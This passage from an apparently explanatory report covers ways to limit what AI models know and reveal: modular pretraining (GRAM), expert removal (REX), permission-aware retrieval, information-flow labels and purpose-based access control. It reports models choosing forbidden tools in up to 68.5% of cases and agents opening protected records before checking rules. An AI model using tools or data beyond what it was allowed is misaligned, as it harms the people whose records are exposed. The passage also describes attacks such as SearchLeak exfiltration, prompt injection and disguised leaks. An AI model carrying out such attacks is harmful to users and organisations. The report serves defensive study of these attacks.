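Roland and colleagues measure each version against an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data. They record how the ordinary model's loss on a subject falls as training proceeds, and write *L*(*s*) for its loss after *s* steps. Running the curve backwards, *L*<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ) is the number of steps it took to reach loss ℓ. The *compute ratio* of another model is

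CR = *L*<sup>−1</sup>(that model's loss) / *L*<sup>−1</sup>(the ordinary model's final loss)

If the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps, and a version without the virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 8,000, the ratio is 0.4. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the user is allowed to access and 0 for the others.

In practice it can't get near 0, because general text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict any English. The useful comparison is with a model that never saw the restricted text. Roland and colleagues made it first with small models trained on children's stories, with four topics, including alien encounters, as the restricted subjects:

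| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, five separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matches filtering in every column, while brief retraining almost completely reverses the unlearning. In one prompt, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots making the noise as they worked in the fields when it was off.

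Loss falls slowly late in training, so a ratio well below 1 can correspond to a small difference in loss. A ratio of 0.6, for example, doesn't mean that a model has lost 40% of its ability. If loss fell in proportion to *s*<sup>−0.1</sup>, that model's loss would be only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four restricted subjects. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as filtering did on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. The compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 with the virology module on.

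Roland and colleagues compared five profiles: the core alone and the core with each of the four modules. Filtering needed five training runs, while GRAM produced all five profiles with the compute of one run, which is the fivefold saving they report.

The possible saving is larger, since each of the four modules can be on or off independently, which gives 16 profiles. Filtering would need a separate training run for each profile. The profiles are only useful if the modules work together. In GRAM, virology performance stayed high when all four modules were on, even though the model had never trained that way. Adapters lost performance on every subject when Roland and colleagues switched on all four.

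Otherwise, adapters nearly tied with GRAM. The researchers pretrained a model without any of the restricted text, froze it and trained one adapter per subject. This method is simpler than GRAM, and it gives a stronger guarantee when the labels are complete, because the restricted text never changes the shared weights. It may not work as well with more restricted text, since adapters have limited capacity.

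GRAM's clearest advantage appears when labels are missing. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their shared weights learned the restricted subjects anyway. Both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, though GRAM's general performance was slightly lower (0.96 compared with 0.99). Absorption is the likely reason for GRAM's advantage, but nobody has confirmed it yet. The researchers had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get this result, so a developer couldn't just reuse the settings from the other experiments.

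### Does the separation improve with size?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while performance on general text and virology, which this profile kept, stayed near that of the ordinary model. The trends were similar for filtering and GRAM. The ratio probably fell because a small model mostly learns general English from a virology paper, whereas a large one learns more virology, which it can't learn from other text. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering worked better on larger models.

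This is encouraging, but the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, so a falling ratio doesn't show that a large restricted model is worse at virology than a small one. The researchers ran each of the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, they changed how they combined batches without adjusting another setting to match, and GRAM's virology score came out higher than it should have.

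Larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but the test was less demanding for them because it always used about half a million tokens from each removed subject. That works out to about a fifth of the smallest ordinary model's training data on the subject, and about 0.2% of the largest's. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the capability, as with a filtered model.

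### REX: moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place when pretraining starts, but most organisations begin with a model that somebody else has already trained, in which hazardous and general knowledge share the same weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, a method for such models. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, because developers can add or delete individual experts.

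1. **Add new experts.** The software counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two, and weakens the originals.
2. **Move the knowledge.** Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text runs without them and changes only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The old ones get no more practice on it, so their hazardous knowledge fades.
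3. **Delete and clean up.** The developer removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what is left.
4. **Fine-tune.** The developer puts the new experts back, trains the whole model to follow instructions, and removes them again before release.

The developer can keep the full model for authorised users and publish the reduced one.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, removing the new experts after the clean-up lowered accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by 2.9 points, from 80.1% to 77.2%. The original model had scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the whole procedure lowered its score by 5.2 points.

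The fall of 48.4 points makes the removal look cleaner than it was. Before the clean-up, the model still scored 62.9% without the new experts, so much of the knowledge was also stored elsewhere in the model, and conventional unlearning was needed to remove that copy. The new experts did matter, though, since another model's score hardly changed when Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of its original experts, chosen at random.

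They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. These are the WMDP biology scores for Qwen3.5:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, the best existing method here | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts attached during fine-tuning and then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, new experts already gone | 32.4% | 63.0% |

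Ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning, even though the training data contained no biology. REX held up much better, but its 42.8% score depends on removing the new experts after fine-tuning rather than before. While attached, they absorb most of what the model relearns, so most of it is lost when they are removed. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% score is probably a better guide to how much their own fine-tuning might restore. REX was also weaker on another model, Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the experts attached during fine-tuning.

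### When subjects overlap

Cloud and colleagues point out that a developer who filters out only text about weapons may leave enough general biology for a model to infer what was removed, while a much broader filter could make the model useless for biology. The experiment in which a model identified Paris from scattered distances shows that models can make this kind of inference.

When Jin and colleagues used REX to remove hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the decline on MMLU, though they make up only 15% of its questions. On Intern-S2, the reduced model scored 68.2% on those ten subjects, compared with 85.8% for a model that had gone through only the RMU clean-up. On all other subjects the two were within a point of each other. The average loss on MMLU is small because most of the exam has nothing to do with biology, but a medical student using the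 public version would notice a much larger loss.

Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when subjects overlap heavily. Lisp and virology are easy to tell apart, but defensive and offensive cybersecurity overlap much more, and nobody has shown that GRAM can put those two in different modules.

### From loss to ability

GRAM's results all rest on how well a model predicts text, which is a reasonable but indirect guide to ability. In the single sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, removing a module increased error mainly on specialist terms, such as "fission" and "scission". A model that can't predict the right term has probably lost some knowledge, but this doesn't show whether it could still help someone who supplied the terms and asked for a plan.

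Rathi and Radford also tested their filtered models on exams and open questions. The models' answers to medical questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct, so in that case higher loss went with lower ability. Jin and colleagues used exams to test much larger models, but GRAM still needs such a test.

It also needs to be tested on a finished chatbot. After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and to behave as people prefer, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. REX's rebound suggests that it could weaken the separation somewhat. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, so the common worry that a model might need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it seems less serious.

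Removing a capability from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from using the relevant information when it appears in the input. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the input included it, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of theirs. If the public version can search the web or a company's documents, the developer must also control what those searches return.

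## Can restricted data be kept outside the model and fetched for each user?

The hospital could leave its records out of the weights. It would use a public model, keep the notes, invoices and trial data in ordinary document stores and databases, and give the model a few passages with each question. Each record would keep its own access list, which an ordinary program can check when somebody asks for the record. Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot work this way.

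### From document to answer

Documents are often too long to hand over whole, so the software works with passages:

1. It cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. It copies the document's access control list onto every passage.
3. It turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and stores them in a search index.
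4. When the clerk asks a question, it looks up her account and the groups she belongs to.
5. It turns her question into numbers too, and finds the closest passages among those she may read.
6. It puts the best few into the model's input, next to the question.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the fifth step as a pair of conditions. For a user *u*, a question *q* and a collection *D*, the search should return

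{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *t* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where *t* is the lowest relevance worth returning and *P* is the permission rule. Search software normally checks only relevance. When Arceo and Narsing left out the permission rule on an index shared by several tenants (customers or departments that use one system), the search returned another tenant's data in 98–100% of their probes. The software was doing its job, since the most relevant passage for a question about Anna Novak's operation really is her patient note. They also assume that the model may reveal anything in its input, so the check has to come before the software assembles that input.

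Software can check a permission without understanding the question. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate between the assistant and the document store that never reads the request, so clever wording can't affect it. The gate checks a role and a relationship, so the hospital could require the reader to be a doctor and the patient to be under her care. Software that infers permissions from wording, as ARBITER does, is less dependable. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites confidentiality filters whose recall dropped to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

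### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the clerk asks why the Novak invoice includes two extra nights, and the software gives the model the two best passages. The index holds these:

| Passage | Relevance | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Note on Novak's infection | 0.91 | doctor |
| Note on her postponed operation | 0.88 | doctor |
| Invoice for her stay | 0.84 | clerk |
| Guideline on infections before surgery | 0.72 | everybody |

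If the software searches before it filters, it picks the two notes, discards both and has nothing left to give the clerk's model. If it filters first, the model gets the invoice and the guideline.

The loss gets worse as the share of readable documents shrinks. In the larger hospital described earlier, with 81,200 documents, the researchers may read 1,200, or about 1.5%. If permissions had nothing to do with relevance and the search kept the best 20 documents, the chance that a researcher could read none of them would be

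(1 − 0.0148)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.74

A researcher's questions would resemble the trial data more than the invoices, so the real figure would be lower. Many searches could still return nothing.

Filtering after the search is also less secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it is not enough on its own for regulated data, because the search has already fetched the forbidden passage and a single faulty filter would let it reach the model. Even a working filter can reveal information. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) reports that, in several databases, users could learn about hidden records from how long a query took or from details of the response. The paper calls the approach fundamentally flawed for databases that allow complex queries.

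Filtering first also has drawbacks. With one shared index, much of the search may go through passages the person can't read, and a fast, approximate search may then miss some that she can. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) warns that missing an authorised record could change a treatment decision. The hospital could build a separate index for each role, but it would then store the guideline three times. For people who may read most of the collection, the paper finds that a single index with filtering afterwards is more efficient.

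Even filtering first may fall slightly short of non-interference. Many search programs give more weight to words that are rare across the whole index. If the patient notes mention warfarin constantly, the word counts for less, and the clerk's results may change order. Liu (2026) notes in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* that removing this influence would require separate statistics for each group of readers. Most organisations would probably accept the influence, since the clerk would still never see a note.

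### Whose account runs the query?

Some questions, such as how many invoices from May are still unpaid, need a database query instead of a few passages. The model writes the query and a tool runs it. As Arceo and Narsing point out, tools often run under the agent's own account, which may have access to far more data than the user does.

*Delegated credentials* avoid this. When the clerk signs in, the identity service gives the assistant a *token*, a digital pass that identifies her and lets the assistant act for her. The surrounding software sends the token with every query, and the database applies her row policies as if she had typed the query herself. If the model generates a query for all the patient notes, by mistake or because somebody manipulated it, the database returns no rows.

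The hospital could instead use one powerful account and have each tool add the right condition to its queries. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) explains why this is fragile. With 20 tools and 15 protected tables, programmers could forget the condition in up to 300 places, and a forgotten condition returns other people's records without any error. If the database enforces the rule, a query that tries to bypass it fails. The software must still give the database the correct user's identity. Some databases can fix that identity for the duration of a connection, so a query written by the model can't change it.

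Careful behaviour by the agent is no substitute for access controls, because opening a confidential record may already be a breach. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) reports that leading agents almost never take a consequential action without verifying it once they have looked at the relevant records. They typically fail earlier, by opening a protected record before checking the rule that governs it.

The check may also have to come before the query. If the clerk asks about "Novak" and the hospital has two patients of that name, the assistant might ask which one she means and list both with their wards, revealing patient data before any permissions are checked. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying permissions before the software shows any candidates. It also separates three checks: whether the user may access this patient's data, this kind of data, and each field in the record.

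### Wrong lists, old lists and leftover copies

Fetching data for each user protects it only if the permissions are set correctly. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026), John reports that Microsoft calls "oversharing" one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that may include sites shared with the whole company and folders opened to groups that nobody has reviewed in years. Before assistants, finding a badly protected salary file could take hours of searching, and most people never tried. An assistant may find it while answering an innocent question. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. His company sells protection against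 this, but the mechanism is plausible.

The permission lists attached to the passages are also copies. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that reads each document's permissions when it builds the index. If an administrator later removes a person's access, that person may still get the document's contents until the next index update. Microsoft's engineers suggest updating more often for sensitive material, or starting an update whenever permissions change. They also identify people by permanent account numbers, because names and email addresses change.

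AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes an optional second check in Amazon's business assistant, Quick. Quick first searches with the copied access lists, then uses the person's own token to check in SharePoint whether she can still open each document it found. The second check blocks documents she has lost access to since the lists were copied. If she has just gained access to a document, she may have to wait for the next update, because the first search still uses the old list, but this delay doesn't expose restricted data.

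Access controls can also fail when a document's permission list is very long. Microsoft warns that its Azure search service supports a limited number of entries per document and may not enforce permissions beyond that limit.

Using the assistant creates other copies of the data. To save money, the software might cache answers to common questions. If the doctor asks about the Novak stay and the clerk then asks the same thing, a shared cache could give her the doctor's answer without a search. The cache must store the required permissions with each answer and check them again before reusing it. Earlier passages may also remain in the model's input after an employee changes departments or a doctor adds the clerk to a chat. Arceo and Narsing propose that the server check permissions again at every turn. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) adds that logs, monitoring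 systems and caches can expose restricted text to administrators or outside contractors who were not meant to read it.

### Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Companies can set Copilot not to process emails labelled "Confidential", even for users who are allowed to read them. This rule failed in early 2026. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, in which the company said a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items in Sent Items and Drafts. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February.

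A second layer of protection failed, one that organisations use partly because they don't fully trust their access lists. The access lists themselves had not failed, since the emails came from users' own folders. England's National Health Service posted the notice on a support site for its staff. According to TahawulTech, the health service told BBC News that the contents of any such emails stayed with the people who had written them and that no patient information was exposed.

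A flaw called SearchLeak was more serious. According to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a combination of weaknesses in Copilot and its web software let outsiders steal emails and authentication codes through specially made links. The security company Varonis found the flaw and Microsoft patched it. Access lists offer little protection against this kind of attack, because the assistant is acting for a user who is allowed to read the data, while the outsider controls where the assistant sends it.

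### When several people will read the answer

Bhatt and colleagues turn the earlier example of Alice's reply to Bob into a general rule: the model may see a document only if everyone who will read the result may read that document. With *V* for the readers of the answer and *R*(*d*) for the people who may read document *d*, the condition is

*V* ⊆ *R*(*d*)

This is their rule for fine-tuned models, applied to one answer at a time.

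At the hospital, a doctor who asks about Anna Novak for her own use gets the patient notes. If the researcher emails the doctor about the trial, the doctor's assistant may draft a reply from the guideline and the trial data. If the doctor copies in the clerk, the assistant may use only the guideline. If the clerk emails the doctor about the two extra nights, the assistant has almost nothing to work with, because the clerk can't read the notes and the doctor can't read the invoices. The readers of a shared document include everyone who can open it, whether or not they are writing in it.

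Asking the doctor to check the finished draft doesn't solve the problem, because a leak can be disguised. In Bhatt and colleagues' demonstration, a confidential revenue figure of $7 million is leaked as a proposal to meet on 7 May. Alice has no reason to be suspicious, and a filter would probably not flag the date. The permission check works because it doesn't depend on interpreting the draft.

If some readers of a message aren't allowed to see a useful document, Bhatt and colleagues require an assistant that sends messages by itself to leave the document out. A supervised assistant may instead ask Alice for explicit consent to use it. The doctor would then see that the reply is about to draw on a patient note the clerk isn't allowed to read. Deciding whether to permit that is much easier than finding a hidden disclosure in a polite email. But consent suits Alice's own mailbox better than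 a hospital, where a doctor may have no right to waive a patient's confidentiality. The hospital would also need a policy on who may consent to what.

An assistant with a long memory has to apply the rule to information it received weeks ago. Liu's design stores each remembered item with its *audience*, the people present when the assistant received it. If the doctor and the researcher discuss a trial result with the assistant, it can later use that result in a conversation with the researcher alone, but not when the clerk joins. If the software can't identify who is present, it uses only public items.

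Liu tested this on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. None of the 200,000 inputs assembled for the model contained a forbidden item, whereas an ordinary search by relevance put forbidden items in 82% of its inputs. The design should keep out every forbidden item if the software identifies people correctly and checks every route from memory to the model. The restriction also made the search results more useful, which was harder to predict. The share of relevant, permitted items that appeared among the top five results was 0.30 higher with the restriction, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

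### Labels that follow data through a task

An agent may read an email, query a database, write a summary and send it to a colleague, all for one request. By the last step, the text may no longer resemble any document with an access list. *Information-flow control* deals with this by labelling each piece of data and carrying the label through every step.

When an agent combines two sources, the earlier rule for passing text between models applies. Written in terms of people instead of permissions, with *R* again for the permitted readers, it is

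*R*(*Y*) = *R*(*X*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ *R*(*X*<sub>2</sub>)

The doctor and the researcher may both receive a summary of the guideline and the trial data. If the agent adds an example from a patient note, only the doctor may receive the summary. No one on the hospital's list may receive a summary of patient notes and invoices, because no single person may read both.

Some products use a simple ranking instead. Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have taken the highest sensitivity label among their sources, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). This works when labels can be ranked from least to most sensitive, such as public, internal and confidential. A ranking can't express the hospital's permissions by itself, because patient notes and invoices are both confidential but different people are allowed to see them.

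Labels may also have to carry over to actions that depend on labelled data. Suppose the doctor tells her agent, "If the notes mention an infection, email the clerk to add two nights." The email contains no words from the notes, but a clerk who knows the instruction can infer the infection from it. The system must therefore treat the email as if it contained data from the notes.

Researchers have used such labels around language models since at least 2024. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) splits an agent into a planner, which decides what to do and sees only trusted information, and an executor, which carries out the steps and may read anything. The split is meant to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking over the agent. Besides confidentiality labels, which control where data may go, this requires *integrity* labels,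 which record how far data can be trusted and control which actions it may influence.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes two later systems that differ in how finely they apply the labels. FIDES keeps one combined label for everything the planner has read, so once the doctor's agent has opened a patient note, it might not be able to send the clerk even a message about a meeting room. CaMeL records the origin and permitted recipients of each value separately, so the agent could still send that message. But CaMeL depends on somebody writing a correct policy for each tool.

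### Releasing data to more people

Labels can only become more restrictive as an agent combines data, so a useful system needs a way to relax them, which security engineers call *declassification*. In Liu's design, each declassification requires an authenticated decision about one item and one set of readers. The permission doesn't extend to anything the assistant later builds from that item. If the doctor lets the clerk read one sentence about the Novak stay, that doesn't also let the clerk read a later summary of the case.

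The amount of information released is easiest to control when the form of the answer is fixed in advance. The hospital might let a program show the clerk a yes or no answer to whether a stay was extended for clinical reasons. That answer still reveals something from the notes, but the hospital can decide once whether to allow it. A free-text explanation could reveal almost anything, so a person or program has to judge each one.

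*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives part of that job to a language model. Its system, FlowSeal, labels records by source. A program outside the agent then checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent classifies the action as sensitive. When its rules don't settle a case, the program has a separate model compare the protected records with the proposed output. That model never sees the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to persuade it, but its judgement can still be wrong.

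### Measured protection and lost usefulness

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against eight ways of extracting private information, and between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. With FlowSeal, the agent scored 72.4% on usefulness in legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Those defences relied on instructions to the agent, and some leaked far more. In one attack, FlowSeal reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5%.

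SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, is much stricter. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A program tracks the confidentiality and integrity labels through the plan and rejects the plan if any step breaks a rule. Otherwise, it runs the plan exactly as written. The system saves results with their labels, and later planners receive only a description of each result.

Girrens and Wang evaluated the label checks on AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, and on their own extension of it, in which an attack can lie dormant between requests. With the checks, one common attack succeeded 0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on the extension. But the agent also completed far fewer tasks with the checks on. On AgentDojo it finished 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 53.0% without them, and on the extension it finished 35.3% instead of 62.5%.

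Most of that loss came from the integrity checks, not from protecting confidentiality. Paying a supplier, for example, requires an account number from the supplier's invoice, which the rules don't trust because it comes from outside. A hospital that only wants to keep patient notes from clerks could use looser integrity rules and probably lose less, but it would be more exposed to attacks like SearchLeak, in which outsiders make the assistant misuse its user's legitimate permissions. FlowSeal scores better partly because Shim and colleagues leave attacks that use hidden instructions, like SearchLeak, to other defences.

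### What retrieval can't supply

Keeping data outside the model makes permissions much easier to change. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital deletes her passages from the index and any caches, and doesn't have to retrain anything. But the model can use only what fits in its input, and some knowledge is spread over too many records to fit.

Suppose the doctor wants to know which patients are likely to need extra nights after surgery. Ten passages about similar patients are poor evidence for this, but a model trained on 50,000 notes might have learned the pattern. In the City 50337 experiment, GPT-3.5 worked out the hidden city after training on thousands of distances, but essentially failed when given up to 200 of them in its input. Newer models can read far more text and reason about it better, so the difference may be smaller now. Sometimes a database query can reveal the pattern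 instead, for instance by counting extended stays by age and type of operation.

Bhatt and colleagues, who work on both approaches, argue that fine-tuning is the more effective way to give a model a company's specialist knowledge, and that retrieval should support it rather than replace it. A fine-tuned model also needs less text with each question, which makes it cheaper to run. The two approaches work well together if everyone who uses the model is allowed to see the training data. The hospital could fine-tune a model on its guideline and invented records to teach it the hospital's terms and procedures, then fetch the real records separately for each user.

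Retrieval also leaves the inference problem unsolved. The clerk may be allowed to read both Anna Novak's invoice for an expensive antibiotic and a guideline that recommends the drug for only one infection. If the search returns both, the model can tell her which infection Novak probably had, without using anything she couldn't read herself.

When the concern is dangerous capabilities, permission-aware retrieval can keep material such as an unpublished virus study from people who aren't authorized to see it. Like adapters, it can't restrict what the public model learned in pretraining, and Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude that knowledge from their guarantee.

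## Can permission depend on what the answer is for?

The hospital's doctor may read Anna Novak's notes to treat her, but not to look for patients who might buy private physiotherapy, even if the doctor also runs the hospital's newsletter. The reader and the record are the same in both cases, so an access control list must either allow both or block both. *Purpose-based access control* makes permission depend on both who asks and what the information will be used for.

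Privacy law already restricts the use of personal data by purpose. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of *purpose limitation*. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and restricting later uses that are incompatible with them. Article 5 also limits the data to what the purpose requires.

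The US health privacy rules under HIPAA include a *minimum-necessary* rule. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more health information than the purpose requires. The rule exempts disclosures to healthcare providers for treatment, so it matters most for work like billing. To justify two extra nights in hospital to an insurer, a clerk might need a diagnosis code but not the surgeon's whole note.

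### A tree of purposes

In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li turn this idea into a rule that a database can apply. They observe that a typical privacy policy specifies what data may be used for, not who may use it. For example, a company may promise to use customers' details only for billing without stating which employees may see them.

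Their method arranges an organisation's purposes in a tree, from general to specific. The hospital's tree might look like this:

```
any purpose
    care
        treatment
        referral
    administration
        billing
        audit
    marketing
        by post
        by email
```

Each piece of data has a set *A* of allowed purposes and a set *F* of forbidden ones. Let *A*↓ be the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and let *F*↕ be the forbidden purposes and everything above or below them. A request for purpose *p* passes if

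*p* ∈ *A*↓ and *p* ∉ *F*↕

Suppose the rules for the patient notes allow their use for care and audit and forbid it for marketing. The doctor's request to use the notes for treatment passes, because treatment is a form of care. Her request to use them for email marketing fails. It would fail even without the ban, because marketing isn't an allowed purpose, but the ban would still block it if an administrator later changed the allowed purposes to "any purpose".

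A ban on one purpose also covers the broader purposes above it. Suppose patients' contact details may be used for any purpose except email marketing. A request to use them for postal marketing passes, but a request for marketing in general fails because it would include email.

An administrator can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, so the hospital can respect one patient's refusal without changing anyone else's record. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) adds strong labels, which apply to every record of a type, and weak ones, which an individual record's label can override. The hospital could use a strong label to ban marketing from all notes and a weak one to allow audits unless a patient objects. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) also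 lets an organisation permit a purpose only under certain conditions.

An ordinary program can make this comparison, and an engineer can verify it. The difficult judgements come before the comparison. A privacy officer has to decide the legal question of whether a new use is compatible with the original one before an administrator can enter the answer as a label. The software also needs to know the purpose of each request. Both the labels and the purpose are harder to establish with a general-purpose model.

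### When training mixes purposes

If the hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes, the model won't contain separate notes that the labels could apply to. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, recognised this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024. It wrote that personal information may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, which usually contain no records that anyone could isolate.

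The EDPB expects developers to give some detail about a model's purpose, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether they plan to sell it or use it internally, but does not require them to list every eventual use. Whether training and deployment have the same purpose depends on the case. The opinion also doesn't settle when an organisation may reuse data it collected for another purpose, so it contains no general answer for the hospital about training on notes written for patients' care.

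The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is stricter. It treats building a model and building an application on top of it as different purposes in its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, and it warns that developers will struggle to justify a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model".

The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* summarises the 46 responses. Developers and some law firms objected that they can't be explicit about purposes when a model's later uses are open-ended. Some civil society groups agreed that nobody could define a specific purpose at the training stage, but they saw this as a reason to doubt the training. The developers wanted a looser rule, but the ICO kept its position.

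Bhatti (2024) argues in *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI* that the principle shouldn't apply to general-purpose models, because their uses are unknown by definition. She would apply it to organisations that fine-tune those models for a particular use. On either view, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records has to name a purpose.

Naming one doesn't settle which uses of the finished model are acceptable. If *P*(*d*) is the set of purposes allowed for record *d*, and *S*<sub>M</sub> is the set of records on which model *M* was trained, the safe rule is

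*P*(*M*) = ∩<sub>d∈S<sub>M</sub></sub> *P*(*d*)

The hospital may use the model only for purposes that every training record allows. If 49,000 notes allow audit and 1,000 forbid it, nobody may use the model for audits. The hospital could train another model for audits without those 1,000 notes. This rule is stricter than the regulators' case-by-case approach, but it follows the same reasoning as Bhatt and colleagues' rule about who may use a fine-tuned model, which is that nobody can tell which records influenced an answer.

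Storing the notes outside the model avoids this problem because each note keeps its own label. The software then only has to work out what the request is for.

### Declared, inferred and fixed purposes

The simplest approach is to ask users to state their purpose. Byun and Li extend the database's query language so that a request ends with its purpose, as in `SELECT body FROM documents FOR treatment`. They acknowledge that this alone would require trusting users completely, so their system also checks whether the person's role may claim that purpose. It can add conditions to the role, such as working hours or a particular assignment.

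This check stops the billing clerk from claiming to treat patients, but a doctor who may claim both treatment and audit can still give the wrong one. A declaration also creates a record, so an auditor can ask why a doctor claimed to be treating 4,000 people in one afternoon. Declarations become less useful if a language model writes the query and fills in the purpose, because the database receives the model's guess. The surrounding software should instead attach the purpose that the person declared.

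Software can also infer the purpose. In Byun and Li's example, an employee in the shipping department opens a customer's address during business hours, using a particular application, so the purpose is presumably shipping. They warn that such inferences may be hard to make both accurately and quickly. The employee can't easily change the department, time or application, whereas a chatbot that infers purpose from the conversation relies on text that the user controls completely. Anyone can type "I'm treating this patient" or claim to be developing a vaccine, which is one reason AI companies now verify the identity of some users.

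Inferring a request's purpose is safer when the inference can only take permissions away. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate of its purpose. The certificate limits the agent to those of its permitted tools that the request justifies. If the doctor asks for a summary of a note, the agent can't send an email during that task. A wrong inference might leave the agent with too many tools, but never with more than its ordinary permissions. The certificate covers one action and doesn't prove that later uses of the data comply.

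The most reliable approach is to fix the purpose in the application. For example, if an administrator registers a program for billing, everything it requests counts as billing, whatever its users type. Byun and Li consider this unsuitable for complex programs that use data for several purposes. A general assistant that drafts letters, checks invoices and summarises notes is an extreme example, and the hospital has to split it into separate programs to fix the purpose of each.

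### A separate deployment for each task

The hospital could run three assistants. One for the wards could search the guideline and the patient notes. One for billing could read the guideline and the invoices. One for the newsletter could see opening hours and the addresses of patients who have agreed to receive it, and could send email. All three could use the same public model with different data and tools, so this doesn't require separate narrow models.

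Each assistant still has to respect its user's permissions. If *R*<sub>u</sub> is what user *u* may read and *R*<sub>p</sub> is what the deployment for purpose *p* may use, the assistant can fetch only

*R*<sub>u</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>p</sub>

The doctor may read the notes, but she can't search them through the newsletter assistant, however she words the request, because that assistant has no connection to them. If the clerk somehow opened the ward assistant, she would get only the guideline.

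*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) shows why the hospital should remove unnecessary tools instead of telling the model not to use them. Many companies connect models to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which has no built-in way to limit tools by role. The paper tested three models on 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was forbidden. Without guidance, the models chose forbidden tools in 48% to 68.5% of cases. When the prompt listed the permitted tools, they still chose forbidden ones in up to 37% of cases. When software hid the forbidden tools from the model and also checked each call, the rate was zero, and this added less than two milliseconds per request.

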